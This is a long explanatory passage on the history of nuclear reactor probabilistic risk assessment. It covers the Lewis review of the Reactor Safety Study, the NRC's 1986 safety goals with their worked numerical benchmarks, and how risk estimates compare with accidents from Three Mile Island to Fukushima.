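Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge because the team had chosen the honest approach, although they strongly disapproved of its having considered the other. The team said it dropped the section because it was not relevant to the task, but Gilbert told the reviewers that leaving it out was right because opponents of nuclear power could have misused the facts. His remark suggests that at least one member of the team cared about how the facts would look, though it does not show that anyone altered a number. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, dissociated himself from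 this part of the reviewers' report. Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, later said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the study was slanted, whether or not anyone had intended it, but that he did not think it was dishonest.

### The Lewis review

Udall had asked the NRC for an independent review, and in July 1977 it appointed a group of seven under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The other members were Robert Budnitz, Herbert Kouts, Walter Loewenstein, William Rowe, Frank von Hippel and Fredrik Zachariasen. Some had defended the study, some had criticised it and some had not been involved. The NRC asked them to clarify what the study had achieved, assess others' comments on it, examine the state of risk assessment, and recommend whether and how regulators should use it. They took testimony for a year and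 reported in September 1978.

Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the study's estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions and could not tell which were larger. For example, the study's team had underestimated how well operators could improvise in an emergency and had adopted many of the regulators' cautious assumptions, which raised the estimate. The team had also dealt inadequately with common-cause failures and might have missed some accidents, which would have lowered it. The reviewers were sure only that the true value could differ from the estimate by more than the factor of five that the team had allowed.

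They reserved their harshest criticism for the logarithmic midpoint, which the team had used for earthquakes because it did not know whether safety systems would fail independently. The team had also used it to estimate how often three neighbouring control rods would fail to enter the core of a boiling-water reactor. The chance that any one rod would fail was 1 in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together one time in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affected every rod, they would fail together one time in a million. The logarithmic midpoint is

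√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

or one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two probabilities is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. The reviewers thought the lower figure was absurd and saw no reason to give it equal weight. The arbitrariness of the procedure, they wrote, "boggles the mind".

The effect on the study's final answer was much smaller than a factor of 500, but it still mattered. Using the NRC's later analysis of the West German relay failure, Lewis and colleagues calculated that a shutdown system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 attempts, or four to five times as often as the study had estimated. At Peach Bottom, failed shutdowns accounted for about 10 of the roughly 26 core melts expected per million reactor-years. Multiplying those 10 by four or five would more than double the total.

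The team's analysis of the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry contained a different kind of mistake. The last four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. The team nevertheless used a formula that treats failure as equally likely at every moment, and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was losing water faster. The reviewers pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that has just used up a full tank in 250 miles has about a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

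Some mistakes made reactors look more dangerous. The team sorted radioactive releases into categories and, to smooth out sharp differences between them, increased each category's probability by 10 percent of its neighbours' probabilities. This slightly raised the estimate of total risk. The reviewers called the method "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

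The reviewers rejected some of the criticisms they heard. They defended the use of expert judgment where data were scarce, comparing it to betting odds in horse racing, which match the results very well over the long run. They also thought that fitting lognormal distributions to almost everything would rarely cause an error of more than a factor of two or three. They were more worried that the team had studied two reactors and applied the results to 98 others without widening the error band. One of the two, for example, had an automatic pump trip that many of the others lacked, and it made a core melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely.

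The health estimates also understated the uncertainty, because the scientists who advised the team on radiation did not represent the full range of expert opinion. The team had allowed for up to three times as many cancer deaths as its central estimate. The reviewers thought that an upper limit of about five times, and certainly no more than ten, would cover most of the disagreement among biologists.

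### Fires, earthquakes and accidents nobody had thought of

The Browns Ferry fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. At the worst point, the reactor's only source of fresh water was a small pump that was not designed for the job and could not have kept up for long, but workers repaired the relief valves in time. The fire did so much damage partly because cables for separate safety systems ran closer together than the design requirements allowed. The Reactor Safety Study did not make clear that fire was an important cause of accidents. But Lewis and colleagues also saw the fire as evidence that trained people could rescue a failing reactor in ways that the study's team had not been able to include in its calculations.

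The reviewers were equally unconvinced that earthquakes contributed little to the risk. The team had assumed that a core would melt only if at least two safety systems failed, but it had not accounted for how many pairs were possible. A plant with ten safety systems, for example, has 45 pairs. The team had also used the logarithmic midpoint to estimate how often a pair would fail together. Two other researchers, Hsieh and Okrent, had allowed for mistakes in design and construction and found that earthquakes might be a significant part of the risk. The reviewers thought nobody had yet studied the question well enough to settle it.

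No analyst can list every possible accident, so the reviewers asked whether the missing ones were likely to matter. In the three years since the study, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled or tripled the estimated risk. Some reviewers concluded that unidentified accidents could add at most a small multiple of the original estimate. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that someone would still find an important one.

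More basically, von Hippel doubted that anyone could analyse a system as complicated as a nuclear plant well enough to be highly confident that its risk was far below the limit set by operating experience. That limit was not very reassuring. For example, 400 reactor-years without a core melt would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above about 1 in 130 per reactor-year, or 150 times the study's estimate.

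### Weak peer review and a "soothing" summary

The study's readers should have caught many of its errors, but they had little chance. The study had no index, and Lewis and colleagues complained that following a calculation meant going from the main report to one appendix after another. Reviewers had little time to comment on the draft, and many of the people qualified to do so worked for the reactor industry, which may have made them reluctant to criticise the study.

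The study team also handled comments badly. It received many that had no technical value, and part of the NRC staff developed what Lewis's group called a "siege mentality". One company identified 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. Some of the team's replies were wrong. For example, the team said that if contaminated groundwater entered a fairly small river, the level of strontium-90, a radioactive isotope, would be well below the legal maximum. The reviewers used the team's own numbers and found that the level would be ten times the limit for drinking water.

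Critics had repeatedly asked the team to label the graphs in the executive summary "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities". The reviewers considered its failure to respond especially bad. They also objected that the summary was written for the public in a "soothing" tone, instead of giving decision-makers the main findings, as is usual in a major report. It compared reactors with cars and aeroplanes, which offer people different benefits, and implied that the risk from reactors was acceptable, although deciding that was not the team's job. The reviewers thought the NRC should have published any such comparisons separately.

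### Why the reviewers still supported the method

Despite all this, Lewis and colleagues called event trees and fault trees a sound method and urged the NRC to use them more. They saw the trees as applied logic, so a bad result would come from poor data, poor statistics or a poor understanding of the plant. They still considered the study the most complete single picture of reactor accident probabilities. They advised regulators to use its findings about which accidents mattered most when deciding what to research and inspect, but not to rely uncritically on its absolute figures.

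An error that affects the estimates for two kinds of accident equally makes the total wrong but doesn't change the ratio between them. At Surry, small leaks caused about a third of the estimated core melts and large pipe breaks about a twentieth. If the team had underestimated both by a factor of five, small leaks would still have caused about seven times as many core melts as large pipe breaks. But an error that affected only one of them would change the ratio. John Ahearne, one of the NRC's commissioners, recalled at the December 1978 meeting that Lewis had thought the numbers too uncertain to use even for comparisons. According to the NRC's transcript, the staff at the meeting disagreed among themselves about what the review group had meant, and many seemed to read their own opinions into its report.

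### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, had already reviewed the study and agreed with most of Lewis's criticisms. But it rejected the claim that nobody could tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply by EPRI's contractor Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study could not have understated the risk by more than a factor of four and had most likely overstated it by a factor of 12. EPRI also disagreed with Lewis's committee about failed shutdowns.

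If those factors apply to the frequency of a core melt, for which the study's error band implies a mean of about 1 in 12,000 per reactor-year, the true figure would most likely be around 1 in 140,000, and at worst about 1 in 3,000. Although the industry had an obvious interest in a lower estimate, Science Applications, Inc. concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supported and quantified Lewis's main complaint.

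### The NRC withdraws its endorsement

The NRC's staff prepared an eight-page draft statement that supported the review group's findings but did not go through past letters one by one, because they thought it better not to dwell on the past. At the December meeting, a staff member said that the earlier praise of the executive summary differed in tone from the review group's verdict on it. Ahearne objected that this was not a matter of tone, since Lewis had said that the executive summary was not a summary of the study at all. The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the NRC to go much further. It argued that the claim that reactors were safe depended on the study, so the NRC would have to reconsider its rules if the study was discredited.

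On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate and accepted the review group's conclusion about the absolute risk figures. It did not reject the rest of the study. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) told the staff to send the NRC's statement and Lewis's report to every known recipient of the study in the United States and abroad.

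Five days later, speakers on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report drew different conclusions from the decision. Kendall said it had demolished the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe. Taylor said the NRC still endorsed the techniques and would use them more. Lewis thought people knew less about the safety of nuclear power than they had supposed, not that it had become less safe. Udall likewise said nuclear power might be safer or less safe than the study had found, but that nobody could any longer tell the public it was as safe as the meteor comparison suggested.

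The statement discouraged NRC staff from using risk assessment at all. Tom Murley, who later ran the agency's reactor licensing office, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC's short history of the study.

The NRC also needed another way to explain why it considered reactors safe. Four days after the statement, Gilinsky (1979), in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study*, told his fellow commissioners that they urgently needed to publish their reasons for licensing reactors. He expected these to rest heavily on the safety record and the quality of the NRC's design reviews. In *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*, given to Congress on 26 February, Hendrie (1979) similarly cited about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation as support for the agency's approach.

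### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, 30 days after Hendrie's testimony, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

The accident undermined both of the NRC's reassurances. It happened within a few years of a study that people had summarised by comparing the chance of a serious accident to that of a meteor hitting a city, and it ended the clean safety record that Hendrie had cited. But it did not contradict the whole study, because Rasmussen's team had expected most core melts to kill nobody in the short term.

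The accident also resembled those the team had warned about, because it involved a small leak and human error. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities still did not adequately reflect the study's findings about such accidents. The accident suggested that the method could identify weaknesses the existing rules had neglected, although a single accident could not show that the study's probabilities were right.

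Official inquiries into the accident recommended greater use of risk assessment, and the NRC slowly returned to using it. By 1982 its new chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered the method important for reviewing licences, writing requirements, assessing new designs and deciding what to inspect. According to the NRC's history, the method recovered partly because analysts no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies and could concentrate on making them safer. The accident also led to calls for the NRC to state how much risk it would accept.

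## The NRC's safety goals of 1986

In May 1979, seven weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards urged the NRC to consider numerical safety goals. The committee admitted that risk estimates were uncertain and that engineers would often have to rely on judgment alone, but it thought numbers could serve as a yardstick for that judgment. Two official inquiries into the accident then told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The agency promised a policy that would do so and would also cover how much weight to give to cost. It finished the policy in August 1986.

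### The Advisory Committee's trial proposal

In October 1980 the committee sent the NRC a set of trial criteria, most of which paired an upper limit with a lower goal. According to the NRC's history, some applied to the reactor itself, including a goal of less than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years. A separate criterion restricted the chance that a melt, if one happened, would release a lot of radioactivity. The committee wanted both because it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than the goal, given sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. If melts turned out to be more common than expected, a strong containment building would still protect the public.

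Other criteria covered the people living closest to the plant and the population as a whole. In both cases the committee set the levels for early deaths five times lower than those for delayed deaths from cancer. It also gave extra weight to large accidents, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people therefore counted as

1,000^1.2 ≈ 4,000 equivalent deaths

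while 1,000 accidents that killed one person each counted as 1,000. An accident ten times as deadly as another had to be about 16 times rarer to add the same amount to the total. On Farmer's line, an accident ten times as large had to be 32 times rarer.

Even a plant that met all these criteria would have had to reduce risk further wherever the cost was low enough. The committee suggested that owners spend up to $1 million for each cancer death averted and $5 million for each equivalent early death. For property damage, it suggested spending up to twice the expected saving, because the estimates were uncertain and some losses had no price. It also considered the loss of an important aquifer or rich farmland, but found no sound basis for a limit.

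### Rival numbers and two workshops

The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed that a plant should add no more than 1 in 100,000 per year to its most exposed neighbour's risk of death, and should have serious core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The Forum chose the core damage limit so that, across the number of reactors it expected, an accident like Three Mile Island would happen about once every several decades. The Advisory Committee had proposed the same limit of once in 10,000 reactor-years for fuel melts.

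Chauncey Starr of EPRI wanted to rely more on utilities' self-interest. A utility loses a very expensive plant if the core melts, so Starr thought protecting the investment would often require more safety than protecting the public would. In his view, the NRC would mainly need to set standards for features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites, and check that utilities were acting in their own interest.

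Two engineers at General Atomics, a reactor designer, drew two alternative lines like Farmer's. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the line for a "balanced" risk policy allowed accidents that caused 100 deaths from cancer, while the line for an "emphasized" policy allowed 0.1, a factor of 1,000 fewer. Engineering calculations could not settle which line was right.

The NRC held two workshops in 1981, in Palo Alto, California, and Harpers Ferry, West Virginia, with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. The first covered general questions, including ethical and political ones, using the Advisory Committee's proposal as an example. The second covered a draft set of goals.

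### From the 1982 draft to the final policy

The NRC's commissioners published a proposal for comment in February 1982. It contained two qualitative goals, two numerical guidelines on deaths, and one guideline each on core melts and cost. Each guideline set a single level instead of both a limit and a goal, and the proposal no longer gave large accidents extra weight.

The cost guideline put a value of $1,000 on each person-rem averted. A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. The Forum had suggested $100 and said this was equivalent to $1 million per life saved, so on the same conversion the NRC was offering $10 million. Suppose, for example, that a core melt would give the surrounding population a total dose of 5 million person-rem, and that a new pump would make melts less frequent by 1 in 100,000 per year for the plant's remaining 30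 years:

5,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 30 = 1,500 person-rem

The pump would be worth buying if it cost less than $1.5 million.

In March 1983 the commissioners adopted a revised version of the goals for a two-year trial. They removed a requirement to make the risk to society "as low as reasonably achievable" and restricted the cost guideline mainly to plants that missed one of the numerical targets. During the trial, the staff could not use the goals in licensing, and opponents of a plant could not argue over them in hearings.

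The staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found them generally consistent, though the result depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty. A steering group of senior staff also recommended averaging the cancer risk over people within 10 miles of a plant instead of 50.

The commissioners agreed on the policy in June 1986, as their chairman, Palladino, was retiring, and issued it in August. It no longer contained the core-melt target or the cost guideline.

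| | 1982 proposal | 1983 trial version | 1986 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt deaths, at most 0.1% of background | Within 1 mile | Within 1 mile | Within 1 mile |
| Cancer deaths, at most 0.1% of background | Within 50 miles | Within 50 miles | Within 10 miles |
| Large core melt, per reactor-year | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | No figure |
| Value of averting one person-rem | $1,000 | $1,000, mainly for plants missing a target | No figure |
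| Large release of radioactivity, per reactor-year | No figure | No figure | Under 1 in a million, for the staff to study |

The commissioners replaced the core-melt target with a promise to seek "reasonable assurance" that a severe core damage accident would not occur at a US plant. This sounds stricter than the old target, because a fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met that target would still have about a one in four chance of such an accident within 30 years. But the promise gave engineers no number to compare their estimates with, as the target had.

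### The two goals and the two health objectives

The first goal is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. The commissioners wanted people living or working near a plant to be able to go about their lives without special concern. The second goal is that the risk to society as a whole should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other risks.

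Neither goal contains a number, so the commissioners added two quantitative health objectives to judge whether plants met the goals. For an average person within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

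To turn these percentages into frequencies, an analyst needs the background risks. About 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, and about 1 in 500 dies of cancer. The objectives are therefore:

Prompt death: 1/2,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 10 million per year

Cancer death: 1/500 × 1/1,000 = 2 in a million per year

The NRC's history gives the same two results, which engineers now use for new reactor designs. Both are rounded, and the Reactor Safety Study's summary, which put the risk of accidental death at 1 in 1,600 per year, would have given about 6 in 10 million per year for prompt death. Someone who lived within a mile of a plant for 40 years at exactly the permitted risk would have a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying promptly in a reactor accident.

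If 100,000 people live within 10 miles of a nuclear plant, about 200 of them die of cancer every year, and the cancer objective allows the plant to add an average of one death every five years. Nobody could detect this increase in death records, since chance alone would typically move the yearly total up or down by about 14.

Both objectives use averages, so the choice of distance matters. Suppose the 100,000 people within 10 miles of a plant each have a risk of 4 in a million per year, twice the objective, and the 2.4 million people between 10 and 50 miles away each have a risk of 1 in 10 million. The average risk for everyone within 50 miles is about 0.26 in a million, so the plant would have passed easily under the 1983 version, but it fails under the 1986 version. The commissioners chose one mile for prompt deaths because the danger of a quickly fatal dose is greatest there. If nobody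 lives that close, analysts must assume that one person does.

The objective for prompt deaths is usually the harder one to meet, even though a severe accident could cause many more deaths from cancer. The permitted cancer risk is four times higher, and analysts average cancer risk over a much larger area, so a plant that meets the objective for prompt deaths will generally be well within the one for cancer.

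The commissioners worried about how the safety goals would sound. They wrote that they were "discussing acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths", and compared running reactors with driving and swimming, which people accept even though some die doing them.

### How core damage came to stand in for deaths

Checking a plant against the health objectives requires all three levels of a PRA, including data on the weather and the number of people downwind. The NRC wanted a simpler test. Its first attempt was to require that the frequency of a large release be less than one in a million per reactor-year (the last row of the table). But the 1986 policy did not define a large release, and the staff spent several years trying to write a definition.

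In 1989 the NRC staff proposed to count a release as large if it could kill one person off the site. But one death among many neighbours is a small average risk. If a release just large enough to kill one of 1,000 people within a mile happened once in a million years, the average person's risk would be one in a billion per year, 500 times lower than the health objective allows. In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition would make the limit on large releases several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the commissioners let them abandon the effort.

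The replacement came from the core-melt target that the commissioners had removed in 1986. The Advisory Committee kept recommending it, and in 1987 proposed that fewer than one core melt in ten should lead to a large release. In 1990 the commissioners told the staff that a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 was a very useful benchmark. EPRI introduced the large early release frequency in 1995, and two years later the NRC staff adopted it, along with core damage frequency, in a draft of Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers how plant owners can use PRA to justify changes to their licences.

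The figures fit together as follows. If core damage happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, and one case in ten leads to a large early release, then

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 large early releases per reactor-year

The health objective for prompt deaths is 5 in 10 million. Dividing it by this release frequency gives the highest chance of death that the average neighbour can have once a release has occurred:

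(5/10,000,000) ÷ (1/100,000) = 1/20

This is plausible mainly because the wind blows in one direction at a time. If a release killed everyone within a mile in one of the 16 wedges that Rasmussen's team used, and nobody in the others, the average chance of death would be 1 in 16, which is slightly too high, but many releases would be less deadly. The staff based the 1 in 100,000 on the results of existing PRAs, and judged that it would ensure a plant met the objective without being much stricter than necessary.

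For cancer, analysts can start directly from core damage. Dividing 2 in a million by 1 in 10,000 gives 1 in 50, so a plant would still meet the objective if an average core damage accident gave each person within 10 miles a 2 percent chance of dying of cancer.

Having separate targets for core damage and large early releases also stops a plant from relying entirely on one line of defence. A reactor that averaged five core damage accidents in 10,000 years, with a containment building that failed in one of every 100 such accidents, would have a large early release once in 200,000 years on average. It would meet the release target and almost certainly the health objectives, but its rate of core damage would be five times the target.

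The NRC staff wanted the policy to include the two new figures, which engineers use most often to apply it. They argued that the 1986 statement needed to match current practice (NRC, 1999), and the agency's executive director sent the commissioners a redraft that included both figures (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The commissioners declined to publish it, preferring to wait for a more thorough revision. The policy has not changed since 1986, so it still contains neither figure.

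### Goals, limits and adequate protection

A plant does not break any rule just by missing the safety goals. In its 1986 policy, the NRC told plant owners that the goals did not replace its regulations and could not be the only basis for a licensing decision. In 2000 the commissioners asked the staff to state explicitly in the redrafted policy that these were goals and not limits.

The legal minimum is still the "adequate protection" that Congress required in 1954. The NRC presumes that a plant meets this standard if it complies with the regulations, but can demand more if someone discovers a new hazard. In 1989 the Advisory Committee argued that the regulations were adequate only if the plants built under them, taken as a group, met the safety goals. The commissioners replied in 1990 that adequate protection was a judgment about each plant and its site, and that they saw no need to define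 it in general or link it directly to the goals.

In the same 1990 memorandum, however, the commissioners told the staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". The staff later pointed out that the policy does not include this instruction (NRC, 1998). The instruction is hard to reconcile with the refusal to link the goals to adequate protection, unless "safe enough" means the point at which the NRC stops asking for improvements.

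The NRC uses the goals when deciding whether to require safety improvements at existing plants. It can order a plant to go beyond adequate protection only if the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. Under guidelines from 1995, lowering the core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly counts as substantial. A plant already below that frequency cannot achieve so large a reduction, so the staff must judge smaller ones, and they pay more attention to those where containment would be likely to fail early. The goals therefore limit the regulator as well as guiding the industry. Travers described them as guidance on "how far to go" when proposing safety improvements.

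Another reason the commissioners did not turn the goals into limits was that they considered PRA results too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, even though by 1990 PRAs of a sample of plants had shown risks below the health objectives. They also acknowledged that how well a company runs its plant is vital to safety, and that nobody could quantify it in the same way.

### Means, missing accidents and sabotage

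The 1986 policy requires analysts to compare the mean, not the median, of their estimate with the objectives, so a wide error band counts against a plant. It also directs them to examine which uncertainties matter most and to support their results with conventional engineering arguments. The Advisory Committee had complained in March 1986 that the staff's plans did not explain how to do this. The Committee approved of showing best estimates together with their uncertainties and omissions, but wrote that how to use such uncertain information in a particular decision "remains to be determined".

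Travers's redraft distinguished three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty arises because an analyst may have the wrong failure rate for a valve, for example. Model uncertainty arises because experts may disagree about how to model human error or common-cause failure. Completeness uncertainty arises because the analysis may leave out some kinds of accident. A mean risk estimate can account for parameter uncertainty and, with more difficulty, model uncertainty, but it cannot include accidents that nobody analysed.

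The 1983 statement left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because, the commissioners wrote, they had no basis for measuring such risks. They added that they intended to do everything necessary to keep those risks very low. The 1986 goals kept the exclusion. Rasmussen's team had also left sabotage out of the Reactor Safety Study. A saboteur can choose the moment when a failure would do most harm and disable two safety systems on the same night, and past failures are little help in estimating how often anyone will try. The NRC therefore compares only the risk from accidents with its objectives. AI developers face the same difficulty, because their capability thresholds often concern deliberate acts such as making a biological weapon.

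### A plant change under Regulatory Guide 1.174

Suppose that a plant's core damage frequency averages 50 per million reactor-years, and its large early release frequency averages 5 per million. The owner has to repair an emergency diesel generator once a year while the reactor is running. The licence allows three days for this, and the owner asks for 14. With the generator out of service, the core damage frequency rises to 200 per million, or 150 above normal. Eleven more days a year would add

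150 per million × 11/365 ≈ 4.5 per million

to the yearly average. If a tenth of core damage accidents lead to a large early release, the change would add about 0.45 per million to that frequency.

The NRC first checks the totals. Core damage frequency would rise to about 54.5 per million, below the benchmark of 100, and large early release frequency to about 5.5, below the benchmark of 10. The staff then apply Regulatory Guide 1.174 to the size of the increase. They treat an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 per million as very small, consider one of 1 to 10 per million if the total stays below 100, and normally reject anything larger. For large early releases, the limits are ten times lower. The proposed change falls in the middle range on both measures, so the staff would consider it. They would also ask whether the plant kept enough independent safety systems and safety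 margins, and whether the analysis covered fires and earthquakes.

If the average person within a mile has a 1 in 20 chance of dying after a release, the change would increase that person's annual risk of prompt death by at most about 1 in 44 million.

At a plant with a core damage frequency of 120 per million, the NRC would expect the owner to propose only changes that lowered the risk or left it the same. The owner could still ask for the extra days, but would have to offset the risk they added, perhaps by installing another pump.

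The example also shows that a yearly average can hide a short period of high risk. For two weeks, the first plant would run at 200 per million, twice the benchmark. The NRC staff raised this problem in 1998, citing pressurised-water reactors operating with a lowered water level, and suggested that a separate goal for temporary conditions might be appropriate. The commissioners never added one to the policy. Small increases can also add up. Eleven changes like this one would bring the plant almost to the benchmark.

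### Cost, 0.1 percent and contaminated land

The Advisory Committee supported numerical goals but warned in 1985 that the policy might place too much emphasis on comparing benefits with costs and too little on defence in depth. The following year it wrote that cost-benefit analysis could become the main factor in safety decisions, when it should be only one consideration. The commissioners partly met this objection by removing the $1,000 figure from the policy. But they said that separate guidance would cover cost-benefit analysis, which the NRC still uses to decide on improvements beyond adequate protection.

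The figure of 0.1 percent was a judgment as well. The commissioners argued that it was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern, but added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. This reasoning does not explain why they chose 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The Atomic Industrial Forum's limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would have been about 2 percent of the risk of accidental death, or 20 times the commissioners' figure. Because the objective is tied to the background risk, a country with more dangerous roads would, oddly, accept more dangerous reactors.

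The second goal, which compared nuclear power with other sources of electricity, had no number of its own. The Advisory Committee could not agree on whether nuclear power should have to be safer than its competitors or only comparable. According to a passage in the 1986 policy that Travers later proposed to delete, experts disagreed too widely about the dangers of coal for the NRC to base nuclear goals on them. The committee's own 1980 estimate of deaths from one coal plant's pollution ranged from 10 to 200.

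Two commissioners, James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, agreed to the policy but attached additional views. Bernthal objected that the health objectives took no account of population density, so that a plant in New York's Central Park could meet them. The Advisory Committee had made a similar point about the cancer objective in 1985, calling it a goal for individual risk because it did not depend on how many people were affected. If each neighbour's risk were exactly at the objective's limit of 2 in a million per year, a plant with 10,000 neighbours would cause an average of one cancer death every 50 years, while a plant with 5 million would cause ten a year. For crowded sites, the NRC relied on its existing policy of encouraging companies to build in less populated areas, which it repeated in the 1986 statement.

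The goals also do not cover land contamination. A reactor accident that killed nobody but forced a city to evacuate for decades would count against the health objectives only through any later cancers. During the trial period, the steering group considered the loss of farmland, water and parks, but recommended leaving out any loss beyond their economic value because it was too hard to quantify. In April 1986, four months before the NRC issued its policy, the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union contaminated a large area. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that land contamination could be a major effect of an accident on society and that no goal addressed it.

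In 2000 the staff still advised against a numerical goal for land contamination, because their methods were weak at predicting it far from a plant. They suggested a general statement that there should be no adverse impact on the environment, but the commissioners agreed only to consider the need to minimise such impacts. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most of the Advisory Committee wanted the NRC to explore broader changes to how it treated economic damage. In 2013 the commissioners chose instead to update the cost-benefit guidance, and wrote that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as adequate protection of public health and safety.

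## How the nuclear numbers have held up

Power reactors have now run for long enough to allow a rough check of the numbers against experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database shows more than 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. In that time five large power reactors have had severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Taking the total as 20,000,

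5 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year

This is two and a half times the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000. It is also five times the 1975 study's estimate of 1 in 20,000, which puts it at the top of that study's error band.

Plant owners' estimates are much lower. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japanese utilities calculate core damage frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Even at the higher frequency, 20,000 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.2 damaged cores rather than five.

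### Arguments over the comparison

One tsunami led to three of the five damaged cores, so the five are not independent evidence. Counting Fukushima as a single accident gives three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 6,700. With so few accidents, chance strongly affects this rate. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, which includes the NRC's benchmark.

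The chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 3 if every reactor had exactly met the benchmark, and about 1 in 900 if every reactor had had an annual risk of 1 in 100,000. The record is therefore compatible with the benchmark, but the average reactor of the past 60 years was almost certainly less safe than owners say their reactors are now. The owners may still be right about today's plants, which have had many improvements.

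People also disagree about which accidents and reactors to count. Some fuel melted at the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Adding those three accidents raises the rate to 1 in 2,500. On the other hand, Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power as its cooling water boiled and had no Western-style containment building, so an American utility can reasonably say that the accident is weak evidence about its own plants. US reactors have had one core damage accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years. At the benchmark frequency, the chance of at least one in that time would be a third or slightly more.

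*Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) gives one of the best-known high estimates of how often major reactor accidents happen. It divides 14,500 reactor-years by four core meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, to get one meltdown per 3,625 reactor-years, then rounds this to one in 5,000. It concludes that the world should expect such an accident every 10 to 20 years, about 200 times as often as the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents had suggested. Counting Fukushima as one accident instead of three would halve the unrounded rate.

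The usual objection to such averages is that they ignore what engineers learned from each accident. In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) used a model that gives more weight to recent years, so improvements can lower the estimate but a recent accident also counts for more. They found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt in the following year by a factor of ten.

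The record since 2011 is too short to settle the matter. Reactors have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years without another core damage accident, but even if the true frequency were 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, a run that long would happen by chance about 30 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the frequency is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, or some 70 years for a world fleet of the present size.

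### Fukushima and the tsunami

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi. The three running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. TEPCO, the operator, had prepared for one of about 6 metres. The water disabled nearly all the generators, along with switchgear and batteries, and the cores of all three reactors melted. This was a common-cause failure of the kind Rasmussen's team had worried about.

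A risk estimate can be correct for every accident it includes and still be far too low. Suppose that pump failures, valve failures and operator errors at a coastal plant would cause core damage once in a million reactor-years, and that a tsunami high enough to flood the generators arrives once in 1,000 years and always melts the core. If the analysts leave out the tsunami, they will report a risk of one in a million per year, when the true figure is about one in 1,000. Better data on valves would not help them find the error, and their error band would not include the true figure.

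In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima site, but managers asked for more study. Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked at Japanese nuclear research institutes, describe this as a missed opportunity to protect the plant. They blame a "safety myth", the belief that a plant was absolutely safe if it complied with the rules. Those rules relied on fixed assumptions that did not allow for such rare natural events, and Japan had been reluctant to add PRA to them.

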